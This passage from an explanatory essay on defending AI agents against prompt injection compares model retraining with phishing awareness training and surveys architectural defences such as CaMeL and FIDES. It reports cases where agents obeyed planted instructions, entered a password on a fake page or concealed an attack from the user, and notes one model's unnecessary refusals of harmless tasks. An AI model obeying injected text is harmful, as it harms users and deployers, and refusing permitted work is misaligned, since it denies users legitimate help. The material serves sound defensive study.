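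Because Chen and colleagues started from the same model each time, they could separate the causes of the improvement. On a test of simple requests, attackers allowed 800 attempts had a 93.7% success rate against Meta-SecAlign. Training against stronger attacks reduced this to 60.9%, and the new formula reduced it further to 13.3%. This is clearer evidence that retraining works than any comparison between two commercial models. On AgentDojo, the average cost of a successful attack also rose, from $5.92 against the undefended model to $34.90.

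Chen and colleagues argue that their results weaken the claim that nobody can rely on a model to be secure, though they still recommend other layers of defence. Kurakin and colleagues doubt that developers should rely on hardening the model alone. The two sets of results differ less than they seem to, because the attacker in SecPO's AgentDojo test was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is several generations older than Gemini 4 Argon. Nobody has reported testing the SecPO model against a swarm of Argon agents.

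Defenders would keep an advantage if no one else had access to the best attacker models. Chen and colleagues found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refused to help build injections, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash complied.

### What still gets through, and what the training costs

Chen and colleagues examined 147 successful attacks on their model and found that many presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, the user asked the agent to repair a Python installation. According to a file in the project, the tests would pass only if the agent also wrote and ran an extra program, which used a weak hash function (a way to compute a short fingerprint of data). The agent did both jobs. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on one benchmark, the agent also completed what the user had asked for, so the user might have had no reason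 to look further.

The restructuring email that researchers reported to OpenAI worked similarly, by hiding a harmful item among office chores. Such attacks are hard to train against because users often want the agent to follow instructions in a document. SecPO assumes that the agent knows which text is untrusted and should never obey it. That assumption suits an email assistant asked for a summary, but not one told to deal with whatever colleagues need, which must carry out some requests in emails and reject others. Chen and colleagues call this an open problem.

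A developer can also push resistance too far. On AgentDyn, a set of 60 harmless tasks in which the agent must change its plan according to what it reads, Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. The undefended Qwen3.6-27B, a far smaller model, completed 71.7%. Unnecessary refusals accounted for much of Opus 5's shortfall. The test is small, and Opus 5 completed only one task fewer than Qwen, but it completed eight fewer than GPT-5.5. Unnecessary refusals may also explain some of Opus 5's advantage over GPT-5.5 on the injection benchmark. Retraining for resistance doesn't have to reduce task completion, because Qwen still completed 71.7% after retraining with SecPO.

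OpenAI expects the contest to continue, and wrote in its Atlas announcement that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### One attempt and many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 0.2% and k at 15, the chance of at least one success is 3.0%.

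An older result shows that attempts against a model are not independent. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave a 17.8% success rate for a single attempt when the model controlled a computer through its graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on. If attempts were independent, the rate would reach 79% after only eight attempts and be indistinguishable from 100% after 200.

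The next table applies the formula to other published figures. In the last three rows, the single-attempt rate is an average over all attempts in the test.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, 28-scenario benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, same benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
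| Opus 5, browsing | 3.70% | 10 | 31.4% | 8.5% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, computer control | 0.54% | 200 | 66.1% | 7.1% |

The formula always gives too high a figure because scenarios differ in difficulty. In Opus 5's computer-control test, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. An attempt there had roughly a 7.5% chance of succeeding, so 200 attempts were almost certain to include a success. Every attempt in the other 13 scenarios failed. The average success rate of 0.54% is therefore too low for the first scenario and too high for the other 13.

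The same pattern probably explains the figures for Opus 4.6. A rate of 78.6% is 11 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-control test has 14 scenarios. If the earlier test also had 14, all 200 attempts failed in three of them.

An average failure rate conceals how much a model's resistance varies between situations. The model may be completely safe in most of the situations it meets, which is good news for a deployer. But an attacker who finds one where it is weak can expect to succeed there soon, and can then use the same approach against every other customer whose agent works in the same way.

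### Ten thousand hostile pages

If a company's agents read 10,000 hostile web pages in a year, and each page has the 0.2% chance of success that Anthropic measured for a single attempt on Opus 5, the expected number of successes is 20. It would be 21 at GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.21% on OpenAI's own test, and 370 at Opus 5's rate of 3.70% in the browser test without safeguards.

Correlation between attempts changes how much the number of successes can vary, but not these averages. If each of the 10,000 pages had an independent 0.2% chance of succeeding, the company would have about two chances in a billion of getting through the year without a successful attempt. If one criminal group copied the same text onto all the pages, the agents might resist nearly every copy or obey a large share of them.

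Injections on real pages would probably do less damage than this, since most people who plant them use weaker attacks than those in the benchmark. A criminal with one of the stronger automated attackers could do more.

To keep the chance of any success in 10,000 independent tries below 1%, the company would need a model that fails no more than about once in a million tries. Testing can hardly establish such a rate, because a developer would need about three million independent attempts without a success to be 95% confident of it. Anthropic's browser test had 1,290 attempts for each configuration. No attempt succeeded with auto mode on, but that result is still compatible with a true success rate of about 0.23%, or 23 in 10,000, and that calculation treats ten attempts at the same scenario as independent.

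## Whether retraining is the counterpart of awareness training

For about two decades, companies have tried to make their employees harder to deceive through yearly security courses and simulated phishing, which uses harmless copies of the emails criminals send to get people to click on a link or give away a password. Anyone who clicks usually sees a page of advice. Reason counted retraining staff among the typical remedies of the person approach, and safety specialists expect little from it. If retraining a model is the same kind of measure, a report on the leaking email assistant should not rely on it either.

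### What awareness training achieves in people

The most informative trial took place in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses eight months of simulated phishing there, with ten emails and 19,789 employees. The hospital randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Four groups saw a training page whenever they clicked the link in a simulated email. The page was either static or interactive, and it gave general advice or explained the email that the employee had just fallen for. The fifth group saw only an error message.

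The groups with training clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the group without it, a relative reduction of 9.5%. The choice of email mattered far more. The click rate was 1.8% for a notice about an Outlook password and 30.8% for one about vacation policy. The benefit of training also varied by email. For a message about a compromised login, the click rate was 3.4% in the untrained group and about 1.1% in the trained groups, but for the vacation notice it was 30% to 32% in every group. By the end of the trial, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had passed seven tests and failed the eighth.

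One reason is that little training took place. Only people who clicked saw a training page, and in a typical month that was about a tenth of the staff. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. The hospital's compulsory yearly course doesn't seem to have helped either. Employees who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had not taken it for over a year.

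More encouragingly, employees who completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who saw one but did not finish it. They may already have been more careful people. Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because employees who completed a static page did no better than those who closed it. But an interactive session took more effort to finish, so those who finished it may have been a more unusual group. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026), however, reports a trial in which Rozema and Davis tested lectures and interactive training on 12,511 employees and found no significant effect from either.

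In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed 14,773 employees of a large company for 15 months and found that a voluntary training page made them more likely to fall for later phishing emails. They suggest that the page may have given some employees a false sense that the company's IT department was protecting them. A short warning at the top of suspicious emails did help, but a longer one listing the reasons for suspicion worked no better.

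In a later trial with 4,554 employees, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tested whether training works through its content or as a reminder. Some employees who failed a test received training material, and others received only a message about the consequences of failing again. The message worked at least as well. Compulsory training did not significantly help the employees who were easiest to fool, and in interviews even they said the material told them little they didn't already know. Lain and colleagues conclude that people fall for phishing because their attention lapses, and seldom because they lack knowledge.

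*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 simulated phishing campaigns among 19,341 university employees. Those who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for everyone else. Hydari and colleagues attribute most repeat clicking to lasting differences between people. They estimate that a click, together with the training page it triggers, raises the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The upper estimate would account for about two thirds of the raw gap, so their claim depends on the true figure being nearer the bottom of the range. The effect was stronger when two successive emails used similar methods of persuasion, which is the opposite of what useful training would produce.

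### The argument for giving retraining the same rank

Someone who knows these results could argue as follows:

1. Awareness training and retraining both change the target of a deception and leave its surroundings alone. After a phishing course an employee can still open the same files and send the same messages, and so can an agent after its model has been retrained.
2. Both teach from attacks that somebody has already seen or invented, while attackers keep inventing more.
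3. Both leave a residue of attacks that succeed.
4. Safety specialists rank awareness training low for these reasons.
5. Retraining therefore deserves the same low rank.

The ranking comes from workplace safety. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US public health agency, ranks protective measures in five levels, from most to least preferred. An employer whose print workers breathe in solvent fumes should first try to eliminate the hazard by stopping the process that uses the solvent. The next choice is substitution, for example with a plant-based ink. Engineering controls, such as ventilation, come third and keep the fumes away from the workers. Administrative controls, the fourth choice, change how people work. They include training, job rotation and rest breaks. Protective equipment, such as respirators, comes last.

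*RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*, a guide for hospital investigators from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, sorts recommendations into stronger, intermediate and weaker actions. Using tubes that physically cannot connect to the wrong device is a stronger action. Software changes and simulator training with regular refreshers are intermediate, while ordinary training, warnings and new policies are weaker. The *Action hierarchy tool* from the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient safety agency in Massachusetts, also rates training as generally weaker than a change to the system, though it acknowledges that system changes can be harder to engineer.

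These guides do not support the fourth step of the argument as it stands. Ventilation ranks well above training even though it also leaves some fumes in the air. CDC prefers the top three levels because they work "without significant human interaction", and IHI calls an action weaker when it relies more on people remembering to do a task correctly. Awareness training is weak by this standard because it relies on every employee doing the right thing every time. Retraining belongs at the same level only if a model is unreliable in a similar way.

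### Reach, memory and attention

Retraining a model differs most clearly from training a workforce in how many each reaches. In a typical month, the hospital's training pages reached only the small minority who clicked, and most of the sessions ended unfinished. Retraining applies in full to every copy of the new version, so a deployer gets the whole benefit on the day it switches.

People also forget their training. In research that Ho and colleagues review, employees' scores on security quizzes fell back to their old level within four to five months of a course, and in one study within a month. A model's weights stay the same until the developer changes them. A new model may still lack what the earlier one learned, so each version needs testing, but that is work for one company rather than for every employee.

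Attention is a harder case. A model does not get tired or rushed, so it lacks the usual causes of lapses in people, but it can still fail to use relevant knowledge in time. *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes a test in which the user asked an agent to open a document that a colleague had apparently shared. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the link, fetched the user's real password and typed it into a fake Microsoft page. It then told the user that the address did not belong to the company and that the page might be phishing. Like the employees whom Lain and colleagues interviewed, the model could recognise deception, but in this case it did so only after entering the password.

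Developers have better remedies for such a lapse than employers do. In the training that He and colleagues tested, a model writes before every action whether that action follows from the user's request, so it reminds itself each time. An employer could ask staff to do the same, but most would stop within a week.

### Comparing the gains

Some retraining has produced much larger measured gains than the hospital's 9.5%. In the AgentDojo test with an adaptive attacker, SecPO reduced the attack success rate by about 89% relative to the undefended model. Meta-SecAlign, the earlier method, reduced it by only about 3%, less than the hospital's training pages did. Results vary widely between retraining methods, and the argument from awareness training describes some of them well.

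The two kinds of figure also come from different settings, since Ho and colleagues measured employees at work and developers mostly measure models on benchmarks. Awareness training used to look good in the laboratory too, where volunteers in one study spent 15 minutes on the material. The benefit shrank in the field because people ignored the material. A model cannot ignore its training, so retraining shouldn't lose its benefit for that reason. Benchmarks could still overstate a model's resistance if their attacks are weaker than the ones criminals eventually use.

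In the hospital trial, the difference in clicks between a poor phishing email and a good one was many times the effect of training. Had the hospital sent only the vacation notice in the first half of the trial and only the password notice in the second, clicks would have fallen sharply, and the hospital might have credited the training. The strength of the attack matters for models too. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted less than half as many scenarios when Gemini 4 Argon attacked it as when a copy of itself did. A developer that tests two versions of a model with different attacks can therefore make the same mistake.

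The evidence is mixed on the second premise, that both measures teach from past attacks. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested six email agents on old phishing messages from public collections, and all six caught every message. The study then had a language model rewrite its own instructions for composing phishing emails, keeping each change that made a particular agent behave less safely. Four of the agents did much worse against the resulting emails, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed comparatively safe. The batches were small, and the test recorded which action an agent chose without carrying it out.

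The four weaker agents resembled staff who have learned last year's examples. One of them, GPT-5.4, caught every message that combined authority with urgency, which phishing courses often warn about, but only a quarter of those that seemed to continue work already under way. The two stronger agents did better. Developers can also use automated attackers to find new attacks before criminals do, which goes further than buying a set of simulated emails, as an employer might. Even so, training on a narrow set of attacks can backfire. After such training, He and colleagues saw one unfamiliar kind of attack succeed more often, and Hydari and colleagues found something comparable in people.

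Differences in training do seem to matter a great deal for models. In a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. General ability explained little of this 17-fold range, and success rates differed widely even between models with similar scores on a hard science test. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training method matters more, though they did not test this by retraining one model in several ways. Nothing in the phishing trials suggests that one employer's course could make its staff 17 times as hard to fool as another's.

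### The same weakness in every copy

A workforce has one advantage over a fleet of agents because its members differ. An email that fools one employee may not fool another, who can then warn the rest. In their 2021 trial, Lain and colleagues gave staff a button for reporting suspicious messages. Employees reported thousands of emails from hundreds of real campaigns that nobody had previously identified, and enough of them reported quickly for the company to detect a new campaign within minutes.

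Copies of a model have no such variety. When the organisers of the Gray Swan competition reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked again at least half the time. Models from different companies also share weaknesses. One approach, with only minor changes of wording, worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Attacks that had worked on the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. All these models date from 2025, and developers have since improved on them. The competition also gave attackers more information about each task than an outsider would normally have.

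In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer gave the user no hint of it. Manipulation may therefore raise no alarm even if it affects every agent in an office, whereas among employees someone usually complains.

The lack of variety among copies of a model can also help the defender. Suppose a company has 100 employees and each receives the message about a compromised login. If they decide independently, untrained employees at the hospital's rate of 3.4% have a 97% chance of producing at least one click. Training reduces the rate to 1.1%, but the chance of at least one click is still about 67%, so a criminal who needs only one password will probably get it. If 100 copies of a well-trained model read the same message, and the model reliably recognises it, all of them will resist, which no course can achieve with a workforce. A company that relies on a single model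 will have long periods without mistakes instead of a steady few, perhaps followed by a day when nearly every copy makes the same mistake.

How soon that day comes depends on how easily an attacker can practise. Criminals who practise on a company's employees have to send them real emails, any of which somebody may report. To practise on an agent, they can often rent access to the same model and try thousands of versions without the company seeing them. Tan and colleagues note that anyone who can run a scoring program against a commercial model can already do this. A developer might spot an account that behaves this way, but nobody can watch someone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

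The rehearsal is imperfect, since an outsider may not know the deployer's system prompt, tools or filters. Tan and colleagues developed six sets of writing instructions, each against one agent. None worked well on all the other agents, and Claude Sonnet 5 caught every email written with any of them. But the argument from awareness training misses the problem because it equates a remaining 1% failure rate in a model with one in a workforce. An attacker can search in private for the attacks that still work on the model and then use them against many companies at once.

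### Guidance in the system prompt

A written warning in the system prompt may be a closer counterpart of awareness training than retraining is. An employer trains its staff by giving them advice in words. A deployer cannot change the model's weights, but it can similarly add instructions about suspicious messages. The instructions take an afternoon to write, and the model has to apply them each time it reads an email.

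1Password, which sells a password manager, tested this idea on eight models in 30 workplace scenarios. Most of the scenarios involved phishing or carelessness with passwords, and only a few involved prompt injection. Meller reports that without guidance the models made 287 critical failures over three runs, such as typing a password into a fake page. With a 1,200-word document of general security advice, they made ten. The model that had scored lowest for safety rose from 35% to 95%. Meller says that the document works like security training for people, by teaching a general method of spotting trouble rather than a list of scams. One of its rules is to check who controls a web address before visiting it, and with the document Opus 4.6 flagged the false Microsoft link while it was still summarising the inbox.

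If this is awareness training, it works far better on models than on people. The obvious reason is that the model receives all 1,200 words every time it starts a task, while the hospital's employees mostly closed the page. But the test favours the method, because 1Password wrote both the scenarios and the advice, and no attacker read the advice and adapted to it.

Other researchers have found a benefit against injections in particular. *INFUSE* (2026) reports 41,824 attacks on 19 models, in which "instructional hardening" was the most effective single defence tested. Its effect on how well the agents did their ordinary work varied by model. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) tests a stricter system prompt in a narrow setting, where a model explains the verdict of a solver (a program that checks logical formulas) and an attacker plants text to distort the explanation.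 The stricter prompt reduced the attacker's success rate from 61% to 14%, but an injection written with that prompt in mind raised it again to 43%.

Advice about particular warning signs is especially easy to exploit. Litvak tested how well 11 models blocked phishing under ten different system prompts. One small model, GPT-4o-mini, let through under 1% of phishing emails when its prompt put security first and 97% when its prompt stressed efficiency. The prompts that best balanced security against false alarms told models to check whether the sender's address matched the link in the email. When an attacker registered one domain and used it for both, these prompts lost up to half of their effectiveness. The models had followed the instruction correctly, and in 98% of the longer explanations Litvak examined, their reasoning was consistent with treating the match as a sign of safety. For some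 models that had done well with general advice, the share of phishing emails caught fell by up to 19 percentage points when the prompt directed them to a specific sign.

Employers run the same risk when they teach staff to look for spelling mistakes, because criminals can correct their spelling. A system prompt also has a weakness that resembles forgetting. In Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder worked less than half as often when it came three turns before the end of the input. Lain and colleagues' finding that the timing of a warning can matter more than its content seems to apply to models too, at least in this case.

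### Where each measure belongs

Guidance in the system prompt is what CDC calls an administrative control, because it describes how to do the work and depends on the agent applying it. Retraining does not clearly belong to any level of CDC's hierarchy of controls.

To a deployer, retraining looks most like substitution. The company replaces one model with a safer one, and none of its staff have to behave differently. CDC advises employers to compare the risks of a substitute with those of the original. This is sound advice here, because a retrained model may refuse more legitimate work or resist attacks in a browser better than attacks elsewhere. Retraining is arguably also an engineering control. CDC says the best engineering controls are part of the original equipment design and need little action from the user. Similarly, a developer builds resistance into the model before anyone buys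 it.

An engineering control should stop the hazard before it reaches the worker, but retraining lets the hostile email reach the model and relies on the model to judge it correctly. No deception could make the wheel-shaped lever in the B-17 feel like a flap, whereas a retrained model has to reject each deception in turn, and a developer can estimate how often it will do so only by testing.

Retraining seems to fall in the middle of IHI's scale. It is a software modification, and training against an automated attacker is a fairly literal form of simulator training with refreshers. The scale counts both as intermediate. The table shows one way to classify the measures discussed so far. Its rows about agents are a judgement, since both scales predate AI agents.

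| Measure | Level in the hierarchy of controls | Strength on the hospital scale | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing course for staff | Administrative | Weaker | Each employee has to notice the deception and recall the advice |
| Security guidance in the system prompt | Administrative | Weaker | The model has to apply the advice to each message, and an attacker can write around it |
| Retraining the model | Closest to substitution | Intermediate | No person has to remember anything, but the model still has to judge each message |
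| Fixed limit on where the agent can send files | Engineering | Stronger | The limit holds when the model has judged wrongly |

Retraining therefore deserves a higher ranking than it gets in the argument from awareness training. An investigator who recommends retraining after the email assistant's leak makes a better recommendation than one who sends a nurse on a course, because retraining changes a manufactured part and has a measurable effect everywhere that part is used.

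Counting retraining as a stronger or intermediate action could still mislead a company that follows the hospital guide exactly. IHI asks investigators to include at least one such action in each review, so a report that recommended only retraining would pass. IHI also asks them to reduce the severity of any harm they cannot prevent. Retraining makes a leak less likely, but the next successful email would do the company as much harm as the first.

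### Staff who are expected to be misled

Companies that build agents have themselves compared them with people. In its December 2025 post about Atlas, OpenAI likened prompt injection to scams and social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away information or money. The company hoped users would one day trust the agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

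The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, a response to that post, calls the comparison misleading. Scams work on people because of inattention, trust and time pressure. Prompt injection works because of a flaw in the technology: a language model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from an attacker's. Companies can train people to resist scams, but only the developer can repair the model. The Decoder argues that equating the two problems shifts responsibility towards users, or at least suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

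The technical point is correct but limited. A clerk who opens a letter containing an order from a stranger does not normally mistake it for an order from the manager, and models have made that mistake. But many recent injections also depend on seeming plausible, as the restructuring email did, and a message from a finance director's stolen mailbox could fool a careful person as easily as a model. The Decoder's assumption that training protects people from scams is weaker, because training gave very little protection at the hospital in San Diego.

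The December post did give users some responsibility, advising them to stay logged out of sites where possible and to check the agent's confirmation requests carefully. Checking those requests depends on the kind of sustained attention that phishing trials have found to be unreliable.

OpenAI used the comparison differently in March 2026. It described a customer service worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie, for instance by claiming that an earlier refund never arrived, and others may make threats. The employer provides rules but expects some lies to succeed, so the refund system limits how much the worker can give any one customer, and other software flags possible phishing emails. OpenAI recommends that companies ask what controls a person in the agent's position would have and build those for the agent. It expects that a sufficiently intelligent model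 would resist manipulation better than a person, but adds that using one may not always be feasible or affordable.

This version largely escapes The Decoder's objection. A refund limit works the same way whether a customer deceives a person or an injection exploits a flaw in a model, so nobody has to settle how alike the two are. The company that builds the system is responsible for setting the limit, and the customer does not need to learn anything. The comparison would be an excuse only if a developer used it to argue that a model's failures are as natural as a clerk's and need no repair. OpenAI does not argue this, since it continues to retrain its models.

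A control designed for a person may be too loose for an agent. Suppose a shop lets each clerk refund up to $50 per customer. A clerk who believes every lie might lose the shop a few thousand dollars in a day before a colleague notices. An agent that handles 10,000 conversations a day under the same rule could lose $500,000 if one message fools every copy. The shop would also need a limit on total refunds.

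## Design changes that limit what a tricked agent can do

A cap on total refunds does not make an agent harder to deceive, but it limits what the deception costs. This is a design-level fix, meaning a change to what the agent can reach or do that still holds after an attacker has fooled the model. A rough formula shows how it differs from retraining:

expected loss = number of hostile messages × chance that each one works × loss per success

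A design change reduces the loss when a hostile message tricks an agent, whereas retraining makes the agent less likely to be tricked. Suppose 20 hostile emails trick an email assistant in a year. An assistant that can send out any file would leak files 20 times, while one that can't send anything when handling strangers' mail would produce 20 misleading summaries instead.

An attacker needs both a source and a sink, so a designer can remove either one (here, the open mailbox or the ability to send) or keep both and control what passes between them. The fixes below are ordered roughly from strongest to weakest, as the hierarchy of controls suggests.

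### Taking away a capability

The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

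External communication includes email and any tool that loads an image, calls a web service or shows the user a link to click, because each can carry data to an attacker. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the channel through which data could leave. But a user who connects tools from several suppliers can recreate the combination, even though no supplier chose it.

The trifecta describes theft, and some injections do harm without stealing anything. The agent that sent a resignation letter disclosed no secret. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers such cases as well. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

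- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for example by deleting a file or making a payment. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the deployer needs another reliable way to validate them.

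Meta applies the rule to an imaginary "Email-Bot", which closely resembles the running example. With B and C only, the bot reads mail only from trusted senders. This keeps the hostile email from reaching the model, but it also blocks mail from new customers and job applicants, and an attacker who takes over a colleague's mailbox can still send the bot messages. With A and C only, the bot has no access to sensitive data, which makes little sense for an assistant that works in a private mailbox. With A and B only, the bot can read everything but can send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

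The last version suits the company best. The hostile email could still make the assistant find the confidential document, but the document would go no further than the employee's screen. This holds only if displaying the answer can't itself send data out, for example through the automatic image loading that EchoLeak used.

An agent can also change configuration during a session. It might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently switch off communication before it opens internal systems. Memory complicates this. According to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, injected text can remain in an agent's memory and reappear in later decisions. If the agent saves a note from a hostile email and reads it the next day, the new session starts with untrusted input. The deployer has to clear these notes or treat them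 as untrusted.

### Planning before reading

Some useful tasks need all three properties. An employee might ask the assistant to summarise the day's emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. The assistant must then read mail, handle private information and send a message. A designer can allow this while preventing the emails from determining which actions the assistant takes.

Willison proposed a way to do this in 2023, called the dual LLM pattern, which divides the work between two language models. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, develops the idea into a complete system. It would handle the employee's request as follows:

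1. A planning model receives the request and descriptions of the available tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the emails, has them summarised, and sends the result to the manager.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the emails as a variable, and the planning model never sees their contents.
3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the emails and writes the summary. It has no tools. The interpreter stores its output as another variable.
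4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. The summary inherits the labels of the emails that went into it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a piece of code that examines the call, its arguments and their labels. The policy allows or denies the call.

Suppose one of the emails contains an instruction to find and send a confidential document. The quarantined model may obey, but it cannot search for or send anything. The program contains no file search, and the email cannot add one because the planner finished writing the program before the email was read. This order of steps defeats a technique that Kurakin and colleagues saw in their strongest automated attacker, which was good at making its own action look like a necessary step in the user's task.

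The labels protect against an attack that leaves the plan unchanged. If the employee asks the assistant to send a report to the address given in an email, the email's author can supply a false address. The address stays marked as untrusted after the quarantined model extracts it, so a policy can block the message. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such systems, works through a similar case.

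Some attacks remain possible. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows formally that an injection cannot add calls to a fixed plan but can cause a wrong answer that the plan then uses. Information can also leak through the choice of action. Suppose the program sends one standard message if a confidential note contains "yes" and another if it contains "no". Neither message includes the note, but anyone who sees which one arrives learns which word the note contains. Labels that track data but not the program's branches do not catch this leak. It reveals far less than a whole file would, but it could matter if the note records whether a merger will go ahead.

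Microsoft researchers built a related system called FIDES. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe an agent that can still choose its next step after each result, which is closer to how most agents work. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both can read the result:

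{Ana, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ben, Chloe, Dev} = {Ben, Chloe}

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. An agent may take a consequential action only if the decision and its details come from trusted data. It may send information only if every recipient has permission to read it. Either policy would stop the leak in the running example, because the decision to send the document came from a stranger's email and the stranger did not have permission to read the document. A deployer can relax the first policy, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message body.

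FIDES hides untrusted results in variables to keep the main model's input trusted. If the main model needs information from them, a quarantined model can return an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. An attacker who controls a yes-or-no answer controls only one bit, so a policy may accept that answer even if it would reject a paragraph.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Without policy checks, every design that Costa and colleagues tested let attacks through, including FIDES, so hiding the text was not enough on its own. Hiding it mainly helped the agent complete more tasks while policies were enforced. FIDES completed 8% more on average than a basic agent using the same model, GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1.

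*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that untrusted input must not be able to trigger a consequential action once an agent has taken it in. The designs include the dual LLM pattern, fixed plans, programs like CaMeL's, and removing the user's prompt from the input once the agent no longer needs it.

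The remaining two designs are simpler. In the "action-selector" design, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results of those actions, which suits a customer service bot that mostly sends people to the right page. In the "map-reduce" design, a separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no. If an agent collects invoices this way, a malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it cannot affect how the agent treats the other files.

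### What the separation costs

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks in its original tests, with comparable task performance. A later study, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger loss in task performance. It ran CaMeL's own code and policies on 57 banking, Slack and travel tasks from AgentDojo. A language model revised each injection over six rounds, with the success rates of earlier versions as its only feedback. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed without an attack, and the percentage of attack cases in which the revised injection succeeded.

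| Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks successful, undefended | Attacks successful, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 | 26.3 | 52.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2 | 52.6 | 8.7 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2 | 28.1 | 34.7 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5 | 38.6 | 16.5 | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2 | 40.4 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

CaMeL gave strong protection, and the few successful attacks were all in the travel tasks. But on average it halved the number of tasks the agents completed. A cautious deployer might accept that loss for GPT-4o-mini, which obeyed more than half of the injections without CaMeL. For Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL lowered the attack success rate by 1.3 percentage points but lowered the task completion rate by 30 points.

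An undefended agent also completes fewer tasks when attacked, but it still completes more than one defended by CaMeL. With injections present, GPT-4o-mini completed 41.4% of its tasks undefended and 24.9% with CaMeL. The case for CaMeL therefore depends on how much harm a successful attack would do.

CaMeL may reduce task completion less with better models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents on professional tasks in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* Giving every agent its own CaMeL system reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This is plausible because the planning model has to write a program for data it has not seen, which a more capable model should do better. The researchers also had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planner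 could not look at an example.

The same work shows a weakness in handoffs between agents. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. One agent read the applicants' records, which contained an injection, and a coordinating agent included the resulting summary in its instructions to a third agent. Each agent's CaMeL system worked as designed, but the third agent's planner treated everything in those instructions as a trusted request, so it also planned an email to the attacker.

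In a larger test, Peters-Gill and colleagues recorded an average attack success rate of 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. No attack succeeded once they sent outside data between agents through a separate channel. They switched the policies off, so the result reflects the separation of planning from reading, and they used only fixed attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that this may be due more to the attacks than to the model.

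### Fixed limits on access and action

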